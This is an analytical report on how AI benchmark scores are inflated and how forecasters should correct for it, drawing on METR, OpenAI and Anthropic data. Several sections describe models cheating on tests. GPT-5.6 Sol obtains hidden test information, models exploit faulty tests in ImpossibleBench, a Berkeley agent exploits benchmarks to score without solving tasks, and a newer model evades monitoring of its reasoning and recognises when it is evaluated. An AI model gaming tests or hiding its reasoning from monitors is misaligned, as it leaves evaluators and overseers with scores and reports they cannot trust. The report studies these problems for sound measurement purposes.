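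An automatic judge counted these cases, and a model can sometimes guess a hidden requirement because it is sensible. Schaeffer and Räuker, whose study the paper replicated, had separated memory from guessing by editing a task so that it contradicted a hidden rule. Kimi K3.1 still followed that rule, but a model that was only guessing should have followed the new instructions.

Models with internet access can also find answers during the test. Reiter's *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks* cites a study by Han and colleagues in which some models' scores fell by 15% when the researchers blocked Hugging Face, a website that hosted some of the test data. Blocking a suspected source and running the test again is an easy check, but it may miss copies elsewhere. Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* reports that models looked for existing fixes online, in the project's history and in installed software.

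### Asking an outsider to rerun the test

An outside evaluator can run a developer's model under the same conditions as competing models, as ARC Prize does with its Standard harness. An independent run can also show that a result was lucky or came from a version of the model customers can't use.

A rerun is less useful for detecting contamination, as the dispute over OpenAI's access to FrontierMath illustrates. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, which it used to advertise o3, and in January 2025 Epoch AI was criticised for not disclosing this sooner. Branford and Kraft argue that such a deal "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". They present no evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems, and acknowledge that widespread deliberate misconduct is hard, if not impossible, to prove.

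If an outsider had simply given o3 the same problems again, a model that had memorised the answers would have repeated them. The outsider needs a held-out test, and a fairly large one. Suppose a developer has access to 250 problems and the evaluator has kept another 50 secret. The model solves 30% of the first group and 20% of the second. The standard error of the difference is:

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 250 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 50) ≈ 6.4 percentage points

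The 10-point gap is only about 1.6 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. With 200 secret problems, the standard error would be about 4 points, and the same gap would be fairly convincing. The two groups would also need to be equally difficult, and the easiest way to arrange that is to divide the problems at random before the developer sees any.

Even if OpenAI's model scored almost as well on the secret problems as on those OpenAI could see, the access could still have given it an advantage. A developer could study the visible problems to learn what kinds of mathematics to train on, which would help with the secret ones too. Agreements about access would therefore have to cover more than training on the exact problems.

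### What each test can detect

| Cause of inflation | Rebuild the test | Compare reported and unreported benchmarks | Audit the tasks and the model's memory | Have an outsider rerun the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised answers | Yes | Partly | Yes, if the model can be made to recall them | Only with held-out tasks |
| Training on similar tasks | Only if the new tasks are different enough | Partly, but not if both groups benefit | Rarely | No |
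| Answers found by searching | Yes, while the new answers are offline | Partly | Yes, from records of the run | Yes, with the sources blocked |
| A harness tuned to the test | Partly | Partly | No | Yes, with a standard harness |
| Publishing the luckiest result | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| Tests that accept incomplete work | Only if the new tests are stricter | Partly | Yes | No |

Training on similar tasks is the hardest cause of inflation to detect with these methods, and the most likely to affect a developer that is trying to be honest. Evaluators can look for it by moving away from the original test in small steps. They might change the numbers in a problem, then its wording, then the type of problem, and finally give the model real work. The point at which the model's performance drops suggests how narrow the improvement was. Success on the last step can also depend on things the original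 test didn't cover, such as whether a project's maintainers would accept the code.

### Measured inflation is often modest

When researchers have measured inflation in leading models, they have often found little. The best models in the GSM1k study did about equally well on old and new problems. The gap Ho and colleagues found equalled less than three months of progress and could have been due to chance. Two of the four base models lost no more than 1.5 points even when they got no credit for leaked questions. MirrorCode uses open-source programs that models may have seen in training. Its makers said initial tests suggested the results were "not dominated by memorization", according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days on a single MirrorCode*, but they could not rule out some effect.

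Faulty tasks can also make a score too low. A forecaster who subtracts several points for contamination but adds nothing for broken tests may end up with a less accurate estimate than the published score.

Inflation of this size matters less to a long-run forecast than many other uncertainties. With time horizons doubling every 4 months, a horizon that is 1.6 times too long makes the forecast date of a milestone less than 3 months too early. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5 to 66 hours, spans almost 15 months of growth at that rate.

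The evidence for modest inflation is biased, because most of these tests look for memorised answers and only Ho and colleagues' comparison could detect much training on similar tasks. Much of the evidence also dates from 2024 and 2025. Researchers reported larger leaks in November 2026, but in a few open models, not the ones that usually set the records in forecasting questions.

For a leading model with no specific signs of tuning, a forecaster could reasonably start by assuming that inflation has made the expected date of a milestone two or three months earlier. She should assume a larger effect if the model does much worse on fresh tasks than a suitable control, or if it recites hidden answers. She should also allow for a larger effect when the long-run question concerns work very different from the test, because none of these studies measured how far the gains carry over to such work.

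## Scoring runs in which the model cheats

A model can also earn credit by breaking a task's rules during the test, whereas contamination and training on similar tasks happen beforehand. New, secret tasks don't prevent this, because their scoring programs can also be faulty. When evaluators catch a model cheating, they have to decide how to count the run, and their decision can change the model's time horizon by more than a year's worth of progress.

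### What counts as cheating

METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting a bug in the test environment, or by using a strategy that the task doesn't allow, instead of solving the task within the expected limits. Researchers often call this reward hacking. The definition depends on what the model does, so METR doesn't have to work out what the model intended. A model that reproduces an answer from its training data breaks no rule, and its run would normally count as a pass.

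Reviewers still have to use their judgement. Suppose a task asks for a faster version of a program, and the model speeds it up by removing a feature that the instructions never mention. One reviewer may consider this a forbidden shortcut, while another may accept it as a legitimate solution. Clearer instructions would prevent the disagreement, and might also stop the model from removing the feature.

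### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR (2026) reported its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the TH1.1 suite. It detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested on the same harness, called ReAct. In one task, the model obtained information about the hidden tests, and in another it obtained source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

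| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval | Above 16 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given | Yes |

All three estimates come from the same runs of the same model, but the highest is at least 24 times the lowest, or about 4.6 doublings. With a doubling time of 4 months, that is more than 18 months of progress.

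The gap seems to have been much smaller for GPT-5.4, an earlier OpenAI model. *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, an AI-generated news report by Smith, gives METR's estimate as 5.7 hours under the standard rule and 13 hours with the cheating runs counted as successes. If those figures are right, counting the cheating runs as successes a little more than doubled the estimate.

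### How each rule biases the estimate

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take people eight hours. It cheats in four of them, and in the other six it solves three tasks and fails three. Had it worked honestly throughout, it would have passed one of the four attempts in which it cheated, so its real success rate is 4 out of 10. The table converts each success rate into a horizon, using the approximation h / (h + t) for METR's fitted curve:

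| Treatment of cheating runs | Success rate | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 3 of 10, or 30% | 3.4 hours |
| Leave them out | 3 of 6, or 50% | 8 hours |
| Count them as successes | 7 of 10, or 70% | 18.7 hours |
| Real ability | 4 of 10, or 40% | 5.3 hours |

More generally, let c be the share of runs in which the model cheats, s its success rate in the honest runs, and q the share of the cheating runs that it would have passed honestly. If every attempt to cheat earns a pass and reviewers catch them all, the errors in the success rate are:

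counting them as failures: −c × q

leaving them out: c × (s − q)

counting them as successes: c × (1 − q)

The standard rule gives too low an estimate because a model that cheats on a task may also have been able to solve it. Counting cheating runs as successes gives too high an estimate because it credits the model with tasks it couldn't have done. Leaving these runs out is accurate only if q equals s, meaning that the model would have succeeded as often in the cheating runs, had it not cheated, as it did in the honest ones. Models probably cheat more on tasks they find difficult, in which case q is lower than s and the estimate is too high. The bias would be smaller if a model cheated just as often on easy tasks.

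Leaving runs out also wastes data. When METR did this for Sol, it had no results for several of the long tasks that were most informative about the model. The upper end of the interval rose to 11,400 hours, which is more than five working years.

METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. All of them depended on which runs its reviewers had identified as cheating. METR also trusts the suite only up to 16 hours, and the highest number was far beyond that. For its overall judgement, METR relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Based on these, it believed that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks.

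This is a good reason to doubt the 270-hour figure as a measure of ability. It is weaker evidence for any particular lower figure, partly because some of it came from the developer. OpenAI's legal and communications teams also had to approve METR's post, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

### A question with a 16-hour threshold

The question "Will METR find that GPT-5.6 Sol has a 50% time horizon above 16 hours?" resolves no if METR counts the cheating runs as failures, and yes under either of the other rules. A forecaster could have predicted the model's ability perfectly and still answered the question wrongly because she expected a different rule.

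If the logarithm of the horizon roughly follows a bell curve on each side of the estimate, METR's intervals imply about a 30% chance that the horizon exceeds 16 hours when the cheating runs are counted as failures, and about a 96% chance when they are left out. These figures are rough, since the intervals mainly reflect which tasks are in the suite.

Comparisons with other models also don't show which side of the threshold GPT-5.6 is on. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours is about the same as Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos Preview, which METR put at 16 hours or more. A model not significantly beyond Mythos could be above or below the threshold.

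TH1.1 also has only 5 tasks that take people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. With six runs of each, METR has at most 30 runs on such tasks, so cheating in a few could affect the result.

If the question relied on METR's tracker, none of the three estimates would have counted at first. METR adds a model's horizon to the tracker once it has an estimate it considers reliable, and it had not added Sol by early September.

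### How often models exploit faulty tests

Evaluators normally have to read through a run to tell whether the model cheated. *ImpossibleBench*, a 2025 benchmark, avoids this by changing the tests for coding tasks so that they conflict with the instructions. In Reiter's example, the tests require a function to return both 4 and 5 for the same input. A model can pass only by cheating, so the pass rate is also the cheating rate.

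*ImpossibleBench* (2025) found that leading models cheated frequently and that stronger models generally cheated more. GPT-5 had the highest rate, at 76%, according to Reiter. If the same is true of ordinary tests, the published trend will depend more heavily on the choice of scoring rule as models improve.

GPT-5 probably cheats much less on ordinary tasks than on impossible ones, where it cheated 76% of the time and could pass no other way. A model has less to gain from cheating on a benchmark where it can solve most tasks. Forecasters therefore shouldn't subtract 76% from GPT-5's other coding scores.

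A team at Berkeley tested how high an AI agent could score by cheating alone. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the team built an agent to exploit weaknesses in eight benchmarks for AI agents. Without solving any tasks, the agent scored 100% on six of them, about 98% on GAIA, which tests general-purpose assistants, and 73% on OSWorld, which tests whether models can operate a computer.

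The Berkeley team designed its agent to cheat, so the results show weaknesses in the benchmarks rather than how ordinary models behave. They do not show that any published score was false. They do mean that a score of 100% on those six benchmarks does not prove a model can do the tasks unless someone has checked how the model got it. Evaluators could run a similar agent before releasing a benchmark and fix whatever it exploits.

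### Finding the cheating

Evaluating one model on METR's suite produces about 1,000 runs. If reading a run took 20 minutes, one reviewer would need more than eight working weeks to read them all. METR reduces the work by using language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, and its staff flag others by hand. Several people then check the flagged runs and decide whether to change the scores. If METR flagged 100 runs and two people spent 20 minutes on each, the review would take about 67 hours of staff time.

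A model's written reasoning can make cheating easier to find. In its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR says that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating. OpenAI also gave METR access to Sol's raw reasoning. METR praised OpenAI for not training against this reasoning, because such training could pressure a model to conceal its intentions.

This method may work less well with newer models. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says that the model is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests, and that it showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated. Both findings are reasons to expect reviewers to miss more cheating, though neither measures how much METR misses.

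Missed cases matter because METR's standard rule then counts them as successes. In the example of ten attempts, if reviewers catch only two of the four cheating runs, they will count five successes and report a success rate of 50%. The real rate is 40%. If m is the share of cheating runs that reviewers miss, the error under the standard rule becomes:

c × (m − q)

The estimate is too high whenever m is larger than q. Forecasters can therefore treat 11.3 hours as a lower limit on Sol's real horizon only if METR's reviewers missed few cases of cheating, or if Sol could have honestly solved many of the tasks on which it cheated. Reviewers can also mistakenly reject honest solutions, which lowers the estimate.

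A fall in the detected cheating rate is hard to interpret because the new model may cheat less or may hide its cheating better. METR says it could become more worried if future models showed much less bad behaviour, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Evaluators could test their reviewers on runs from impossible tasks, where every pass must be a cheat. If the reviewers identified 36 of 40 such passes, they would be missing about 10% of cheating, at least of that kind.

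### The influence of prompts and harnesses

METR believes that the prompts in the harness and the exact wording of tasks can influence how often models cheat. A developer or evaluator can therefore change a published horizon without changing the model's ability. If a clearer prompt stopped all cheating in the example of ten attempts, the success rate under the standard rule would rise from 30% to 40%, and the horizon from 3.4 to 5.3 hours. With a doubling time of 4 months, this would look like about two and a half months of progress. If evaluators counted cheating as success, the same prompt would instead lower the success rate from 70% to 40%.

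Training could have the same effect as a better prompt. If OpenAI trained a later model to cheat less without improving its other abilities, that model's published horizon would rise above Sol's 11.3 hours, and a trend line through the two models would show a capability improvement that had not happened. But the later model would be more useful to a company automating its research, because staff would discard less of its work. A forecaster interested in that use may therefore prefer to count cheating as failure. Someone who wants to know what a model could do if it always followed the rules also needs an estimate of q.

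Evaluators can estimate q directly by fixing the fault that a model exploited and running the task again. This takes more work than rescoring the old run, and the model may find another fault. Testing a clearer instruction takes less work than fixing the fault, but the model may not follow it.

Cheating rates are also hard to compare across harnesses. METR's statement that Sol cheated more than other public models applies only to the ReAct harness. Ideally, evaluators would publish the cheating rate with the horizon and name the harness and prompt they used.

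### A rule for forecasting questions

The treatment of Sol in June is not a safe guide to how METR will score later models. In the title of their November update on TH2, Kinniment and colleagues describe research-related capabilities as "getting harder to measure". A question about TH2 should state how to count cheating instead of assuming that the TH1.1 rule still applies. One possible rule is:

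1. The question resolves on METR's estimate with detected cheating counted as failure.
2. The judge also records METR's estimates with the cheating runs left out and with them counted as successes, if METR publishes them.
3. If these estimates fall on different sides of the threshold, the judge reports the answer together with the full range and labels it "sensitive to scoring".
4. If METR publishes only one estimate and doesn't explain how it treated cheating, the judge uses that estimate and labels the treatment "unknown".

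Under this rule, a question about whether Sol's horizon exceeded 8 hours would resolve yes without a label, because all three estimates are above 8. A question about whether it exceeded 16 hours would resolve no, with a range of 11.3 to over 270 hours and the label "sensitive to scoring". A forecaster should revise her long-run forecast much less after the second answer than the first.

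## Comparing benchmark scores with real work

Passing secret tasks without cheating shows only that a model can do test tasks. Forecasters of research automation also need to know how much of the score carries over to real work. In 2026, METR and several AI companies published evidence on this that seems to conflict. By one estimate, benchmarks make models look capable of tasks 33 times longer than those they can reliably do inside OpenAI. Yet METR also concluded that AI was making Anthropic's research much faster.

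### Two causes of a gap

A model can do worse at work than on a benchmark because developers have inflated the score, or because the test tasks don't resemble the work. Only inflation is a Goodhart effect, since unrepresentative tasks would mislead forecasters even if no developer optimised for the benchmark.

METR listed several such differences when it introduced time horizons, and Witkin quotes the list in his critique. A program scores every benchmark task, models don't have to cooperate or compete with other agents, resources are rarely scarce, and few tasks penalise mistakes. Lee adds that tasks in real workplaces depend on other tasks and other people, that their goals can change, and that colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. Horizons can also vary greatly between kinds of task, even when the models haven't improved. METR's researchers found horizons 40 to 100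 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software tasks, partly because models perceive images poorly.

A new benchmark helps to separate score inflation from the effect of differences between tests and jobs. Suppose a model passes 60% of the tasks on an old benchmark, 55% on a new one of equal difficulty, and 35% of similar jobs at a company. About 5 points of the 25-point gap between the old benchmark and the jobs are then inflation, and the other 20 come mostly from those differences. Some of the 20 points may also be inflation, because training on similar tasks raises scores on both benchmarks.

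### Would maintainers accept the code?

SWE-bench Verified relies on automatic tests, but in a real project a maintainer also has to agree to add the code. In a study published in March, METR (2026) had four maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects review 296 repairs by five AI models. The repairs covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 faults. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each repair.

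The reviewers also judged 47 repairs that people had written and the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of these, so some of their decisions were a matter of taste or chance. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%. For example, a model with 34% of its repairs approved gets an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were on average 24 percentage points below the automatic ones, with a standard error of 2.7. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the repairs that passed the tests. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, and some broke other code or did not fix the fault.

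METR also converted both sets of results into 50% time horizons:

| Model | Horizon with automatic tests | Horizon with maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old version) | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 min | 4 min |
| GPT-5 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 min | 8 min |

These horizons are rough estimates because the benchmark's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths. But using maintainers' reviews instead of automatic tests clearly changes the results, and it affects some models more than others. GPT-5 ranks second on automatic tests but joint last in the reviews, because maintainers found its code quality much worse than that of the Anthropic models.

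The study does not show that the models could not write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and revises the work. METR thinks better prompts could fix many of the problems. The newest model tested was from 2025.

METR may also have been slightly too harsh on the models, because it assumed that maintainers would reject every repair that failed the automatic tests. In a small check, it found a valid repair among the failures for only one of 27 faults. OpenAI found many overly strict tests in its audits and explains that the projects' developers wrote them to check one particular repair.

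Maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than automatic scores, but this result is fragile. When GPT-5 was excluded, leaving only models that led the field on release, the difference was 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. Even if the gap did widen, that would not prove that inflation was growing. If maintainers always accept half of the repairs that pass automatic scoring, a rise in the pass rate from 40% to 60% widens the gap from 20 points to 30.

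The study also doesn't show how much of the gap is a Goodhart effect. The tests never measured style, so part of the gap was there from the start. A developer that rewards models only for passing tests could widen it, because the training would not reward maintainable code.

### How much time AI saves developers

A productivity trial measures how long people take to do their own work with and without AI. Most earlier studies found that AI made programmers faster, but they often used artificial tasks. METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) tested developers on real tasks from projects they already knew. Sixteen developers took part, according to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming. They listed tasks they planned to do, METR randomly allowed or banned AI for each one, and the developers recorded how long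 each took.

The tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. This surprised METR, since the best models of the time could complete 40 to 52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified on their own. But these developers already knew the code well, so AI could save them little time beyond what they spent writing prompts and checking answers.

METR began a second trial in August 2025. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones contributed more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February:

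| Trial | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, original developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR reports the later results as "speedups" of −18% and −4%, and the minus signs are easy to misread. *Vibe Coding* describes the estimate for the original developers as essentially unchanged, but it had changed from a clear slowdown to a probable speed-up.

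The second trial probably underestimates the benefit of AI. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without it, and 30 to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI saves 5% of the time on nine of them and 90% on the other. The average saving is 13.5%, but if the developer withholds the task with the 90% saving, the measured average falls to 5%.

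Lower pay may have put more people off, since METR offered $50 an hour instead of the original $150. Task times also became harder to measure, because developers did other work while waiting for an agent. METR calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the improvement, and is considering shorter, more intensive trials and trials with fixed tasks. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, puts METR's overall estimate at a 6% speed-up. With assumptions that deliberately favour AI, the figure rises to about 20%.

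METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models do make developers materially faster. The two trials give a rough idea of how a longer horizon carries over to this kind of work. In 2025 the best published horizon grew almost fivefold. Over a similar period, for the original developers who returned, the time tasks took with AI fell from 119% to 82% of the time they took without it, an improvement of about 1.45 times. The horizon measures work a model does alone and the trials measure help given to a person, so the two numbers need not match, but a forecaster who expected developers to become five times as productive would have been badly wrong.

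Faster coding can also create work elsewhere. *Vibe Coding* cites data from the software company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. Individual developers produced more with AI, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change all grew several times faster than their output.

### Tasks that need judgement

Researchers also have to decide what is worth doing, and no automatic test can check those decisions. METR therefore included tasks requiring judgement when it evaluated publicly available models for the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues.

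Models had to design AI evaluations and score philosophical arguments. METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring the arguments. Newsroom America relays both results from MIT Technology Review.

Models do seem to be improving at such work. METR rated the evaluation designs of recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models from a year earlier were clearly below it. If both findings are right, a design can clear METR's bar without being good enough for its staff to use. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

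Comparing the models' designs with people's would help. Maintainers rejected almost a third of the human repairs in the SWE-bench study, and experts may be at least as strict when they judge ideas. Adding a few categories, such as "useful after an hour of editing", would also show progress that a yes-or-no judgement misses.

The older suites had no tasks like these, so their scores never measured this kind of judgement. A model could have a long horizon and poor research taste even if its developer had ignored METR's chart, so these weaknesses are not a Goodhart effect.

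### Naam's comparison

Naam argued in *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026) that time horizons greatly exaggerate what AI can do inside AI companies. He estimates that models succeed at 80% of tasks that take about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. The 80% horizons he infers from benchmarks are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google, which works out to about 8.8 hours and 6.2 hours.

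Naam estimates those longer horizons from a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, using a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points. An error of five points in the score would double or halve the ratio. The longest horizon on the METR chart he reproduces is 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. That is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes, though newer models have probably passed 4 hours.

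Naam's figure for OpenAI is higher than the company's own data imply, because he allows for faulty tools and for requests that were ambiguous or impossible. His figure for Google comes from his reading of a chart that Google DeepMind published with Gemini 4 Argon. It covers only one period, so it can't be used to measure growth.

OpenAI has published more detail. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described how an AI classifier looked at researchers' sessions with coding agents and judged whether the agents had done what the researchers asked. OpenAI grouped tasks by how long it estimated a person would need, and left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain. A November update under the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), gives these success rates for agents working on their own:

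| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These figures allow a rough check of Naam's figure. If we place each group's tasks at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale and draw METR's success curve through the two October points, we get an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. This agrees with Naam's figure partly by luck, because his includes an upward adjustment and the curve has to extend far below two hours.

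The same curve shows much faster progress at a 50% success rate. The 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling every 5 months, which is not much slower than METR's recent trends. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes, doubling every 19 months. Naam's claim that real-world horizons are growing dramatically more slowly than forecast is about the 80% level. Each month has only two points, so neither growth rate is precise, but the difference between them is large.

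Some requests will fail however capable the agent is, and these affect the 80% horizon most. Suppose one request in ten is impossible. An agent then has to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. If the curve has a slope of 0.5, the impossible requests shorten the 80% horizon by a factor of 2.6, but the 50% horizon by a factor of only 1.4.

Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. If researchers gave agents more monitoring tasks, the overall success rate would rise even if the agents stayed the same.

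### Are the two horizons comparable?

METR and OpenAI measure different things in several ways:

| | METR's suite | OpenAI's internal data |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Self-contained tasks with clear instructions | Whatever researchers ask agents to do |
| Human time | Measured or estimated for a skilled person new to the project | Estimated for each task |
| Human help | None | In the September data, at least one intervention in over half of successful 4-to-8-hour tasks |
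| Success | An automatic score | An AI classifier's judgement, with uncertain cases left out |

Different definitions of human time could explain much of the gap. Kwa and colleagues timed newcomers, who can take 5 to 18 times as long as a project's maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates describe a researcher who already knows the project, a task that METR would list as two hours could appear in OpenAI's data as 7 to 24 minutes. Naam accepts that this might explain a tenfold difference, which would leave a factor of only 3.3 unexplained.

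The gap also depends on how success is judged. In the SWE-bench study, replacing automatic tests with maintainers' decisions cut the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 50 minutes to 8, a factor of about 6. Multiplying this by 5, the smallest difference in human time, gives about 30, so the two differences could explain nearly the whole factor of 33 without any score inflation. But this assumes that OpenAI's classifier is as demanding as a project maintainer, and that OpenAI's time estimates refer to insiders. If either assumption is wrong, the two differences explain less of the gap.

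Human help has the opposite effect. METR's agents get none, so if the company counts a task as a success after a researcher has corrected the agent, its results look better and part of the gap is hidden. The November figures are for autonomous success, which avoids most of this problem.

Naam is still right that a long benchmark horizon does not mean an agent can reliably do a day's research at OpenAI. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI found its models did worse on real tasks from employees than on METR's original suite. But a ratio of 33 is not an estimate of score inflation, and treating it as one would blame developers for differences that METR acknowledged from the beginning.

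### Shifting a forecast by a factor of 33

The effect on a forecast follows from the date-shift formula, D × log2 k. A factor of 33 is about 5 doublings:

4 months × log2 33 ≈ 20 months

If horizons double every 7 months, the shift is 35 months. If they double every 4 months, Google's factor of 41 gives a shift of 21 months. Even a very large constant gap therefore delays a milestone by only two or three years.

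A difference in growth rates could matter far more. This table shows how long it would take to reach an 80% horizon of one working month, or 167 hours:

| 80% horizon now | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 19 months |
|---|---|---|
| 8.8 hours, inferred from benchmarks | 17 months | 6.7 years |
| 16 minutes, on OpenAI's tasks | 37 months | 14.7 years |

The 19-month doubling time comes from extending a curve through two points, so it is a poor basis for a forecast. But the table shows why it matters whether the 80% horizon at work is really growing that slowly. We would learn this sooner from better data on tasks of 5 to 60 minutes than from another record on METR's chart.

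A forecaster also has to avoid making the same correction twice. If she chose a one-month horizon on METR's tasks as her milestone because she expected models to be worse at real work, she has already allowed for some of the gap. Naam notes that the AI Futures Project's forecasters knew that benchmark times and real times could differ considerably. The 20-month shift applies in full only if she defined her milestone in terms of real work.

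### METR's investigation of Anthropic

Research at an AI company could speed up even if its agents rarely completed long tasks alone. METR spent 11 weeks, from August to October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing staff at Anthropic. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

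The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A third-party summary, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, describes it as built from hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. To detect acceleration, Anthropic fits a line with one bend to the scores and compares the slopes before and after the bend. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's scores have grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

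In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi accepts that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump in progress with Claude Mythos, with progress otherwise continuing at the old pace. METR also had access to models that Anthropic had not released. Including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made that explanation much harder to defend.

METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though it considers this estimate very uncertain. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR did not think they could explain why it lasted.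 Naam cites a different analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration.

Outsiders can't settle this disagreement because they can't see much of the key evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, but accepted that leaving them out makes METR's work harder to check.

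The assessment also relies on a benchmark index, so it shares some of the weaknesses of benchmarks that it might otherwise help to resolve. METR's estimate, as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, concerns "well specified tasks". METR warns that the index covers easily checked work and may exaggerate the real improvement. It also warns that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Internal benchmarks are harder for other companies to target, but Anthropic's own researchers can tune models to them.

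### How much faster are the researchers?

Two researchers at METR have tried to work out how much AI must be speeding up Anthropic's staff. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the doubling of overall progress. She did not work on the assessment or see the redacted parts. Her argument has three steps:

1. Progress comes from more training compute and from better algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve by more than twice the old rate to double the total. She uses a range of 2 to 3 times.
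2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so labour has to increase by the square of 2 to 3, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more labour, perhaps 10 times as much.

Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that they were about 12 times as productive with the newest internal model. This matches Cotra's figure, but METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic staff for its small sample and the framing of its questions. Cotra also stresses that her figure is very uncertain. If labour mattered more than experiments in the second step, the required speed-up would be smaller.

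Kwa (2026) instead bases his estimate on code output at Anthropic, which had reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He calculates that if the code was as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree. The rise in bugs and review time at other companies makes the assumption about quality doubtful, as do maintainers' opinions of AI code, although this evidence concerns different programmers and mostly older models.

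Naam's 16 minutes and METR's factor of 1.9 can both be roughly right. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly assisted them and made few fully autonomous contributions. A researcher who hands ten 15-minute jobs to agents can save much of a morning, even if no agent could do the morning's work alone. OpenAI researchers said they would give up a median of 30% of their team's compute to keep coding agents for three months. The question was hypothetical, but the answers suggest that short tasks add up to something valuable.

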